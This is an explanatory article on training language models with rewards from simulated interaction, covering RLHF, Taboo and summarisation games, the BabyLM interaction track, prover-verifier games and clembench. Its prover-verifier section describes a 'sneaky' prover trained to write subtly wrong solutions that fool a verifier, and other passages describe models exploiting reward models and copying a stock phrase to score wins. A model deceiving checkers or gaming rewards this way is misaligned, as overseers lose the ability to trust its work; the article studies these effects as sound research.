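# Training language models to communicate with rewards from simulated interaction

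## Two ways to reward a language model for what it says

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers train such a model further to turn it into a conversational assistant. For most of the short history of chat assistants, this further training has relied on people's opinions of the model's replies. Developers can instead put the model into a conversation that has a purpose, check whether the conversation achieved it, and compute the reward from the result. An *interaction reward* is a training signal computed this way, from how an interaction turned out rather than from a person's comparison of replies.

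The party game Taboo illustrates the difference. One player has to get a partner to say the target word on a card without using the forbidden words printed underneath. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025), a study of such games as training material for language models, reproduces a round between two people. The target is "ugly", and the forbidden words are "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The first clue is "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." The partner guesses "eyesore". The clue-giver then explains that the word has more to do with the quality of a person or thing than with a nuisance, and the partner guesses correctly.

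Read on its own, the first clue is better written. It is a fair dictionary definition and breaks no rule, while the second clue hardly makes sense without the wrong guess before it. Someone comparing the two on paper would probably, and reasonably, pick the first, even though it led to the guess "eyesore". A reply can be judged better and still have a worse effect, so it matters whether a training method uses the judgement or the observed effect.

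### Instruction tuning and RLHF

All the methods start with a model trained to predict the next word. During pretraining, the model reads a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights to give more probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. This teaches the model a great deal, but doesn't make it particularly likely to answer a question. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a plausible continuation because text on the web includes lists of quiz questions.

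Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fixes this with examples. People, and more recently other models, write prompts with good replies, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before, though usually only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. After enough examples, it answers "Paris". However, the model learns to reproduce particular replies, and the data doesn't show which of two acceptable replies is better or which replies to avoid.

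Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), whose OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example replies for instruction tuning, giving a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The tuned model then produced several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. Each pair has a *preference label*, a person's judgement that one of the two replies is better.

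A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict those labels. It reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as a popular choice for the purpose. Call the gap between the scores of two replies $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The probability that a judge prefers the first reply is then

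$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the replies score the same, the model predicts an even split among judges; a lead of one point predicts that 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring reply, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training pushes the scores in whatever direction makes the observed labels most probable, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the reply the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected.

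In the last stage the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, trains to score highly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the reward of each sampled reply, so a reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about $2.3\beta$ of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model trained without the penalty tends to produce only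 a few high-scoring answers.

Two algorithms come up constantly in this literature, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DPO (direct preference optimization). PPO is a reinforcement learning method that improves the model in limited steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits each step by removing any gain from changing an action's probability too far. DPO has the same objective but trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

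In the InstructGPT evaluation, labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert now describes RLHF as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but any proposed method for training conversational models still has to be compared with it.

Standard RLHF rewards a model for a single reply, although Lambert notes that the method can handle longer conversations. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment, meaning that the model receives one prompt, gives one reply and collects one reward, and then the episode ends. Training therefore doesn't include what a user does after reading the reply, such as asking a follow-up question or trying and failing to follow the advice. The labellers also did not write the prompts, and Ouyang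 and colleagues acknowledge that what a user meant could differ from what a labeller took the user to mean. Any two labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which is respectable for such an open-ended task, but on the rest their labels would train the model towards opposite preferences.

### The parts of an interaction

An interaction reward needs more machinery than a prompt and a score. In its simplest form there is some private information $w$ that only the speaker has. There is the speaker, the model $\pi_\theta$ in training, and a *partner* $\rho$, which is whoever the speaker communicates with during training. At each turn $t$ the speaker produces a message $m_t$, which can depend on $w$ and on everything said so far, and the partner produces a response $a_t$, which can depend only on the conversation. The result is a transcript $\tau = (m_1, a_1, \ldots, m_T, a_T)$. A success function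 $R(w,\tau)$ turns the transcript into a number, and training looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w,\; \tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\,\rho)}\big[R(w,\tau)\big].$$

For Taboo, $R$ could be 1 if the partner says the target within the allowed number of turns and no clue contains a forbidden word, and 0 otherwise. If the conversation has only one turn and no partner, and a learned reward model replaces $R$, the formula becomes the RLHF objective without the KL penalty, which a designer can add to either.

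Horst and colleagues use a somewhat fuller version of the same scheme. A program they call the Game Master gives each player its instructions, relays messages between the players and tracks the state of the game. For every turn, the transcript records the context a player received and the player's response. It ends when the game is either completed or aborted, and a scoring function specific to the game evaluates the whole record. Since the players know different things, Horst and colleagues also define a "perspective function" that reduces the record to what one player experienced, because that is the only part the player could have learned to act on.

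None of these parts comes with the model. Someone has to choose each one.

| Part | In the Taboo episode | What the designer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The target and its forbidden words | Which words, how hard, and how close to anything people need to talk about |
| Partner | The guesser | A person, a model with fixed weights, or a copy of the speaker that changes as the speaker does |
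| Rules | No forbidden words, a limit on turns | What counts as a breach, and whether a breach costs a little or ends the episode |
| Success function | Whether a guess matches the target | Partial credit, a price for each extra turn, anything else that should count |
| Restraint on the speaker | None in the game itself | Whether to keep a KL penalty, and how strong |

The success function is probably the part to be most suspicious of, because training doesn't reward the speaker for anything the function leaves out. If $R$ ignores the number of turns, a speaker that reaches "ugly" after ten rambling clues gets the same reward as one that reaches it after two. Tact and truthfulness also go unrewarded unless they change the outcome. Preference labels are vaguer, but that helps here, because a labeller who dislikes a rude reply can mark it down even if nobody thought to list rudeness as a category.

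Horst and colleagues draw three distinctions between kinds of feedback. The first is whether the feedback is *goal-directed*. An RLHF reward model rates whether a reply is appropriate, whereas a game score measures whether the reply moved the game towards an outcome. The second is whether a program can compute the feedback or a learned model is needed. These two distinctions are independent. A reward model that grades solutions to maths problems is goal-directed but learned, while a program can check the final answer without a learned model. The third is whether the feedback comes from a conversation of several turns, in which each player has to make sense of the other. The Taboo score is goal-directed, can be computed by a program and comes from such a conversation. Horst and colleagues claim this last property as new.

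The remaining distinction is between feedback from *inside* the conversation and feedback from *outside* it. "Eyesore" is inside feedback because a participant says it while playing, and the clue-giver learns from it what went wrong. The final score is outside feedback because it comes from a program that monitors the game without taking part. Horst and colleagues state explicitly that they train on outside feedback. An interaction reward therefore need not come from the partner. The partner makes the outcome depend on what the speaker said, and the score can come from a program or, as in some later work on chat assistants, from another language model that reads the transcript.

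*Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes the reward model in RLHF as a "user simulator". This is true in the limited sense that the reward model stands in for a human who would otherwise have to give feedback. But the person it simulates only marks replies. That person never misunderstands a clue or makes a guess, so the language model never has to recover from either.

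### Where the idea comes from

The basic setup, in which a speaker and a partner share in success, is more than half a century old. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention against W. V. Quine's attacks. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recount that Lewis began with very simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, which used one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. In such cases, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal then acts. Both do well if the act fits the state.

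Suppose the two states are equally likely, and there are two signals and two acts. If the sender shows the same number of lanterns in both states, the receiver can only guess, and succeeds half the time. The familiar code succeeds every time, and so does the same code with one and two swapped. Either code is as good as the other as long as both parties keep to it. Lewis's point was that this makes meaning conventional. It is also a warning for anyone who trains language models this way, because rewarding success alone rewards any shared code, and something more is needed to make that code English.

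Lewis relied on rational agents with common knowledge of their situation. According to the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, this assumption limited the model's influence among naturalistic philosophers because such agents already have meaningful thoughts before they exchange any signals. But *David Lewis in the lab*, by Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, found that small groups of people playing these games can quickly develop conventions of signal meaning, seemingly without explicit agreement. *Trust in Language Grounding* (2022) describes experiments in which several robots interact and converge on a shared lexicon according to their success at the task.

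A more practical line of work began in the late 1990s, when engineers started to train dialogue systems on simulated users. They did this because a system that learns by trial and error needs a great many conversations, most of them bad, and real callers will not sit through them. Wang and colleagues survey work that replaces real users with simulated ones for the same reason when training models to generate and edit text.

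*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) makes the most ambitious argument, which is about language itself. It sorts the evidence available to a learner into five "world scopes", from a curated corpus through the whole internet, perception and physical action to social life. It objects that passive training, in which text is generated and then evaluated, cuts an utterance off from its effects on other people, which are a rich source of learning. A toddler who says "You're so lame!" to someone learns from the reaction what the word does, which a definition would not teach. The paper argues that to learn the effects of language, an agent has to take part in activities such as negotiating, collaborating or comforting someone.

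Research on children supports the same conclusion. Usage-based theories of language acquisition, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reviews, hold that people infer the system of their language from patterns of use in pursuit of some goal. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (2018) also states that children acquire language in interaction with their parents.

It is not clear how much of this applies to language models. Models that learned chiefly from text have become fluent conversational partners since 2020, when Bisk and colleagues took slowing gains on some benchmarks as a sign that training on text was reaching its limits. The analogy with children is also loose, because a child uses interaction to learn a language and these models already have one. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model that can follow instructions well enough to play,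 and they leave learning from scratch to others. The case for interaction rewards needs only the narrower claim that neither a corpus nor a set of ratings records what a particular utterance did to a particular listener, which seems largely right.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, make a broader version of the case. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, presents their thesis as a move from learning solely from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions and observations. The rewards they have in mind come from the environment at large, and conversation is only a small part of that. The reply *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that such agents would differ in kind from today's language models, but argues that nobody knows,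 even in outline, how to make them care about what people want. The success function of a word game raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

### The hopes, and a partner who is also a model

The most obvious practical reason to want interaction rewards to work is the cost of labels. Lambert puts the data budgets that RLHF required on the order of \$100,000 to \$1 million, which open research groups could not afford. A game needs no labels. Once someone has written the rules and the scoring program, each further episode requires only the computation to play it, although that is not trivial when two large models generate every turn.

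Rating a single reply favours whatever looks best at that moment, which tends to work against a clarifying question because it answers nothing. Rewarding the whole transcript can favour the question if it leads to a better result later, so a model can learn a strategy that spans several turns. In the Taboo episode, even the failed clue arguably helped, because it drew out a wrong guess that showed the clue-giver what to correct. But learning such a strategy is not easy, because a single reward at the end does not identify the turn that earned it. A winning transcript can contain several useless clues, and a crude training method will reinforce them along with the good one.

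The most interesting hope is that rewards from interaction will teach a model to be intelligible. Players of a game like Taboo cannot win unless they understand each other, so, as Horst and colleagues put it, the score carries an implicit pressure to use language as others use it. Because unclear clues lose, nobody has to specify what makes a clue clear.

That argument depends on who has to understand the speaker. Simulated interaction is inexpensive because the partner is also a language model, so training rewards the speaker for being understood by that model. The partner may share the speaker's training data, associations and blind spots, and in self-play, where copies of one model take all the roles, it shares them completely. A clue that works on such a partner could baffle a person, and the partner could fail to understand an explanation that a person would find clear. *Multimodal Grounding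 for Language Processing* noted in 2018 that humans cannot necessarily interpret the language that artificial agents learn. Bisk and colleagues, who are among the main advocates of learning by participation, would not count most of this training as social learning, because by their definition a learner reaches the social level only if achieving its goals requires cooperating with a human.

This is a serious doubt, and it partly applies to RLHF too. The reward model is also a model, and the language model can exploit its errors, which is one reason for the KL penalty. But a reward model is trained to match human judgement on tens of thousands of rankings that people made for that purpose, while a simulated partner relies mostly on the human text it was trained on to respond as human listeners would. Whether that is enough once another model starts training against it is an empirical question.

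## Rewards from a listener who must use the message

In the simplest form of this training, the speaker sends one message and the listener has to use it. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) built such a set-up in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, motivated by how children learn language rather than by chat assistants. Most children hear no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, while a model such as Llama trains on about 10 trillion. Children may need fewer words partly because they get feedback on whether other people understood them. Stöpler and colleagues therefore paired a weak speaker with a fluent listener to test whether a reward for being understood would improve the speaker's English.

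### The summarisation game

Earlier experiments of this kind mostly used pictures. The speaker described one of several images, and the listener had to pick it out. Captions are short and concrete, with little room for abstract ideas or complicated syntax, so Stöpler and colleagues replaced the picture with a passage of text. The speaker summarizes the passage, and the listener has to answer a ready-made question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker doesn't see the question, so the summary has to cover whatever someone might plausibly ask.

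The listener is UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model that its developers had fine-tuned on 17 question-answering datasets. It is a *frozen partner*, meaning that its weights do not change while the speaker trains. Freezing it keeps the two models from developing new meanings for words, which can happen when both learn.

A program scores the listener's answer against the true one with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between texts. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, calculates the share of each text it covers, and returns the harmonic mean of the two shares. If the true answer is "20 July 1969" and the listener writes "July 1969", the shared words make up two thirds of the true answer and all of the listener's, so the score is 0.8. A correct answer that shares no words with the true one scores 0.

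With nothing else in the reward, the best summary is the passage itself. A speaker that copied every word would tell the listener everything and learn nothing about syntax or meaning on the way. The message therefore needs a cost. Stöpler and colleagues considered cutting summaries off at a limit, but preferred to subtract a penalty because it gives a smoother signal. For a passage $c$, a summary $s$, the listener's answer $\hat a$ and the true answer $a$, the version that penalises length is

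$$\text{Score}_{\text{length}} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE}(\hat a, a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|},$$

where $|s|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of summary and passage, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much brevity counts.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive this is to $\lambda$. One summary is full and the other is telegraphic, meaning it leaves out every unnecessary word, as old telegrams did.

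| | Full summary | Telegraphic summary |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score (ROUGE-L) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Length, as a share of the passage | 70% | 30% |
| Score at λ = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.335 | 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.33 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.125 | 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05 |

The full summary gets a slightly higher reward than the shorter one at $\lambda = 0.1$ and a clearly lower reward at $\lambda = 0.5$. The rewards are equal at $\lambda = 1/9$ (about 0.11). Above that, the speaker gets a higher reward by dropping words, even though its listener answers worse.

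Stöpler and colleagues expected this, and tried a second penalty that should resist it:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{surprisal}} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE}(\hat a, a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{S_L(s)}{S_L(c)}.$$

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, $S(x) = -\log P(x)$, and psycholinguists have long used it to estimate how hard a text is to process. The subscript $L$ means that the listener model supplies the probability. The speaker's own probabilities would be a poor measure because training changes them. Text without its function words ("the", "of", "was") is less predictable, so each remaining token has higher surprisal. Suppose that the surprisal of each token in the telegraphic summary from the example above rises by half. The summary's surprisal is then 45% of the passage's rather than 30%, and if the full summary's stays at 70%, the tie moves from 0.11 to about 0.17.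 A shorter summary still has an advantage, because every extra token adds some surprisal, but the advantage is smaller.

### What the speaker learned

Before training, Stöpler and colleagues confirmed that bad text lowers the reward by giving the listener damaged passages. The listener did best when it received the true answer, next best with the whole passage and worst with nothing. Deleting stretches of text or swapping words within sentences gradually lowered its scores.

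However, removing all the stop words, common words that carry little content, hurt the listener's performance only slightly. Stöpler and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that a speaker has some incentive to write grammatically even under a length penalty. It seems at least as much a reason for pessimism, because if the listener copes well without "the" and "of", the speaker gains hardly anything by including them and is penalized for the extra length.

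The next experiment came closest to a child's situation. The speaker started with random weights and trained on next-word prediction over a 70-million-token sample of web text. It then alternated between this training and the game, for which Stöpler and colleagues set aside another 30 million tokens. They left out the penalty to give the speaker the best chance. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the speakers soon began producing nonsense. Adding supervised training on news summaries didn't help. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and a model this weak probably never wrote a summary good enough to reinforce.

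For the third experiment they took the published, fully pretrained T5-small and trained it on the game alone. They tried five values of $\lambda$ for each penalty, with three random seeds per setting. This time the reward rose. Without a penalty the listener's answers improved, but the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it, so the speaker was moving towards copying the passage, though it never fully did. But with heavy penalties the reward fell below its starting value. This happened at $\lambda = 0.5$ and above with the length penalty, but only at 0.9 and above with the surprisal penalty, so the surprisal penalty leaves more room for a summary that is both short and useful.

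The style changed as predicted. As the weight on the length penalty increased, the speaker used fewer function words and its text became denser. The surprisal penalty had much less of this effect. For a passage about the Apollo landing sites, the speaker with a length penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$ produced only "(31 mi) above the Moon." With the surprisal penalty at the same weight, it wrote three roughly complete sentences. One of them describes a NASA orbiter as landing 50 kilometres above the Moon, but in the passage it orbits at that height. The reward penalizes this mistake only if the question is about the orbiter.

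The game did not improve the speaker's grammar. Stöpler and colleagues ran an automatic checker over the summaries and also used BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of almost identical ones. The speaker scored close to 50%, the level of guessing, before the game and no better afterwards, and the length penalty made it worse.

This negative result may be weak evidence because the experiment was small. T5-small has 60 million parameters, training lasted 240 steps, and the passages and questions came to about 540,000 tokens. Stöpler and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest longer runs, more data and other models. Longer runs and more data might well improve the summaries, but the reward seems unlikely to favor correct grammar as long as the listener hardly needs the small words.

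### Interaction in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, tested the same hope on a larger scale. The 2025 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), added an interaction track to encourage learning from a teacher. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entrants could use a second language model as the teacher, chosen from a short list whose largest model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The teacher could give scores, comments or new training text, but the student had no access to its weights or probabilities, since that would amount to copying the teacher. The student could take in at most 100 million words from outside and generate at most 100 million of its own.

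Most of the work in this track was closer to teaching than to communication. In the organisers' baseline, the student continues a text, and Llama rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trains on the corrected version and learns to prefer it to its own attempt. In the winning entry, BLM, the student continues a story, and Llama's marks for coherence, readability and creativity serve as the reward. In neither case does the teacher depend on the student's text for a task of its own. BLM's teacher is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores a text, and its role is closer to that of an RLHF reward model than to that of the listener in the summarisation game.

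BLM reached an overall average of 37.6, against 37.3 for the baseline. In the strict track, where models learn from 100 million words of text without a teacher, the best submission reached 39.0 and the best baseline 43.5. That submission came from a workshop paper outside the competition, and the organisers trained the baseline themselves using the previous year's winning design. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text, though only four teams took part. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the following year, merges the interaction track into the strict ones, partly because no interaction entry had outperformed the strict-track models. This is a little harsh on BLM, which scored above both official strict-track winners (36.6 and 35.5).

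Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) entered the same track with *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, which trained for communication more directly. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of transcribed talk between children and their caregivers, then tried to make its replies to a caregiver more appropriate. Two versions used DPO. In the first, the preferred reply was the real child's next utterance and the rejected reply was a random child utterance of the same length, so no person had to compare replies. In the second, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model playing a child wrote the preferred replies.

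Four more versions used PPO, each with a different reward: the word overlap between the model's reply and Llama's, the similarity in meaning between those two replies, a score from 0 to 5 from an LLM judge, and the reply's probability under Llama compared with that of ten replies Llama generated. In the dialogue test, the task is to pick which of two child replies really followed the caregiver's remark, so chance is again 50%.

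| Training | Dialogue test (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue pretraining only | 64.3 | 56.1 |
| DPO, real child replies | 68.4 | 55.6 |
| DPO, replies written by Llama | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| PPO, similar meaning | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| PPO, mark from an LLM judge | 60.6 | 55.3 |
| PPO, probability under Llama | 63.7 | 55.1 |
| The organisers' interaction baseline | 58.1 | 72.2 |

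All four PPO rewards left the model slightly worse at recognising a real reply, and nothing changed its grammar. DPO had an advantage on the reply test because its training pairs have the same form as the test. But the pairs with Llama's replies also have that form, and training on them gained only about half a point. Real children's replies evidently contain something that a model's imitation of a child lacks, although some of the gap may be because Padovani and colleagues matched lengths only in the real pairs. The PPO runs were also unstable, and the judge's scores began to fall after about 3,000 steps. Padovani and colleagues call the study a pilot and did not search thoroughly for better settings.

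One reward in this literature does come from something like a listener's reaction. According to Padovani and colleagues, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2025) predicted whether a parent would respond to an utterance with a clarification request ("What did you say?") and rewarded the child model for utterances predicted not to prompt one. The model produced fewer ungrammatical utterances, as intended, but its scores on BLiMP and a similar test hardly changed.

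Two studies had more encouraging results. Ma, Wang and Chai (2025), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, found that a student model learned words more efficiently when it alternated between its own attempts and ordinary training, with a teacher demonstrating better continuations. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, improved the quality of a small model's dialogue with targeted training after pretraining, though adapting the teacher's language to the student added little. Both methods include examples of what to say, which a reward alone doesn't provide.

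In small models, interaction has mostly improved the behaviour that the reward measured, and sometimes not even that. Grammar has not yet improved as a side effect, despite hopes that it would. A richer source of reward may not be enough to change this, because one number per message gives very little information about which word was wrong.

### A listener that checks

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, started with models from the GPT-4 family that already wrote fluently. The speaker, called the prover, writes out a solution to a grade-school arithmetic problem. Its partner, the verifier, is a much smaller model that judges whether the solution is correct.

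The method was meant to fix a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding the prover only for correct final answers raised its accuracy, but its solutions got longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People checking them under a time limit became slower and made more mistakes. The solutions had lost *legibility*, which in the paper means that a reader can follow a solution well enough to spot any error in it.

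Paying the prover to convince the verifier is not enough by itself, since a small model is easy to fool. The prover therefore plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts anyway. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect, and learns to score the correct ones higher. Its loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as that of an RLHF reward model, but a program that checks the final answer supplies the labels.
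2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover trains with PPO in both roles. The round usually ends when the sneaky solutions score as high with the verifier as the correct helpful ones.

Both models then go back to their starting weights for the next round. Only the verifier's training data carries over, and it now includes the latest tricks.

The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Call this difference $V'$. Then

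$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The helpful role calls for a correct solution and the sneaky role for an incorrect one. The last line has a surprising consequence, which is that a helpful prover that gets the right answer but explains it less convincingly than average loses a full point, just as it would for a wrong answer.

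Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles under this reward, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the arithmetic. With the better reward, a small classifier could still separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

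Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the mistakes that got through became subtler. One early incorrect solution that scored well rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". One from a late round works out a paint bill sensibly, except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the bill includes four gallons rather than three.

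In the most important test, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. About half the solutions were correct, and the contractors were not told how they were doing. After leaving out four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. As the rounds went on, readers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. The Decoder, a news site, reported that readers made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone.

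This is some of the best evidence that training against a model can make text clearer to people, but the method mostly kept the solutions readable while accuracy rose. By the end, the helpful prover was about as legible as the model had been before this training, when it had learned from mathematics that people wrote. The evidence that readers got worse at catching the sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

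Results with verifiers of different sizes bear on the worry that a partner may share the speaker's blind spots. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions degenerated. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, which would make a copy of the speaker a poor judge of the speaker's clarity.

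The helpful prover was clearly more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Part of it may come from using the same text as both the prover's working and its explanation. They proposed letting one model solve the problem without constraints on its working and training another to write up the solution.

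Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, take up this proposal. They train a solver purely for correctness, then freeze it and train a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Their study follows up the earlier work but does not replicate it, so the result with human readers still rests on a single study of easy arithmetic with known answers. The known answers matter as much as the listener, because the verifier needed a program to mark solutions wrong before it could learn to resist plausible mistakes. No such program exists for most of what people ask a chat assistant.

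## Rewards from dialogue games scored by a program

A program can score a word game because the game's designer decides what counts as winning. Horst and colleagues built Playpen around 15 *dialogue games*, which are rule-based activities in which players pursue a goal mainly by talking. The games come from clembench, a benchmark that Chalamalasetti and colleagues published in 2023 to test language models in conversation. Clembench also has a large archive of games played by other models. Horst and colleagues compared training a model to imitate games from the archive with having it play its own games for reward.

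### How a game becomes a score

Each game has a prompt template, and filling in its blanks gives one *instance*, such as Taboo with the target "ordinary". The clue-giver's prompt contains the target and the forbidden words "common", "normal" and "plain", while the guesser's contains only the rules. Clues must start with "CLUE:" and guesses with "GUESS:", and the guesser has three tries. The Game Master, the program that runs the game, checks each message against the rules before passing it on. When Llama-3.1-8B played both parts without any training on games, its first clue was "Something that is usual or expected" and its first guess was "Norm". After the second clue, "Not fancy or special", it guessed "Ordinary".

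Breaking a rule usually ends the game. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should point a teammate to several words on a shared list. The same Llama model gave the clue "storm" for "hail" and "mountain", and a copy of the model, playing the teammate, guessed "hail" and "storm". "Hail" was correct, but a guesser may not repeat the clue, so the Game Master aborted the game.

In Private/Shared, the model might play a travel agency's customer and answer an agent's questions. Between questions, the Game Master checks whether the model can identify which facts it has already shared. Some of the 15 games have no conversational partner. In the map games, for example, a single player explores a building while a program describes each room.

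Clembench combines two measures into one number, the *clemscore*:

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{percentage of games validly played} \times \text{average quality}}{100}.$$

Quality runs from 0 to 100 and usually measures success at the task, but only in games that reached a valid end. On the seven types of game that Horst and colleagues later used for training, the original Llama-3.1-8B played 58.50% of its games validly with an average quality of 33.15, so its clemscore was 0.5850 × 33.15 = 19.39. The percentage and the quality score are both averages that weight each type of game equally, so a type where almost every attempt is aborted counts as much towards quality as one where every attempt is valid.

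Players can also win a game without communicating. In the reference game, one player describes one of three grids of characters and the other has to pick it out, so even a useless description wins a third of the time. Older prompts for this game included the example description "Filled as T". Horst and colleagues found that in about 53% of the games the program scored as successes, the describer had copied this phrase, although no grid in the data was shaped like a T. They discarded those games.

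### Learning from eight attempts at the same game

For learning by reward, Horst and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Any such method has to decide whether a result was better or worse than expected. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected result. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the *advantage*

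$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Playpen uses groups of eight games, all starting from the same instance. Suppose the model wins two of them, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each win has an advantage of about +1.73 and each loss about −0.58. If it wins only one game, that win gets +2.65 and each loss −0.38, so rarer wins have more influence. If it loses all eight, or wins all eight with the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

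The update then makes the tokens of better-than-average games more probable and those of worse ones less probable. With $u_{i,t}$ for the probability of token $t$ in game $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability when the model played the game, training maximises the average over many groups of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\!\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(u_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

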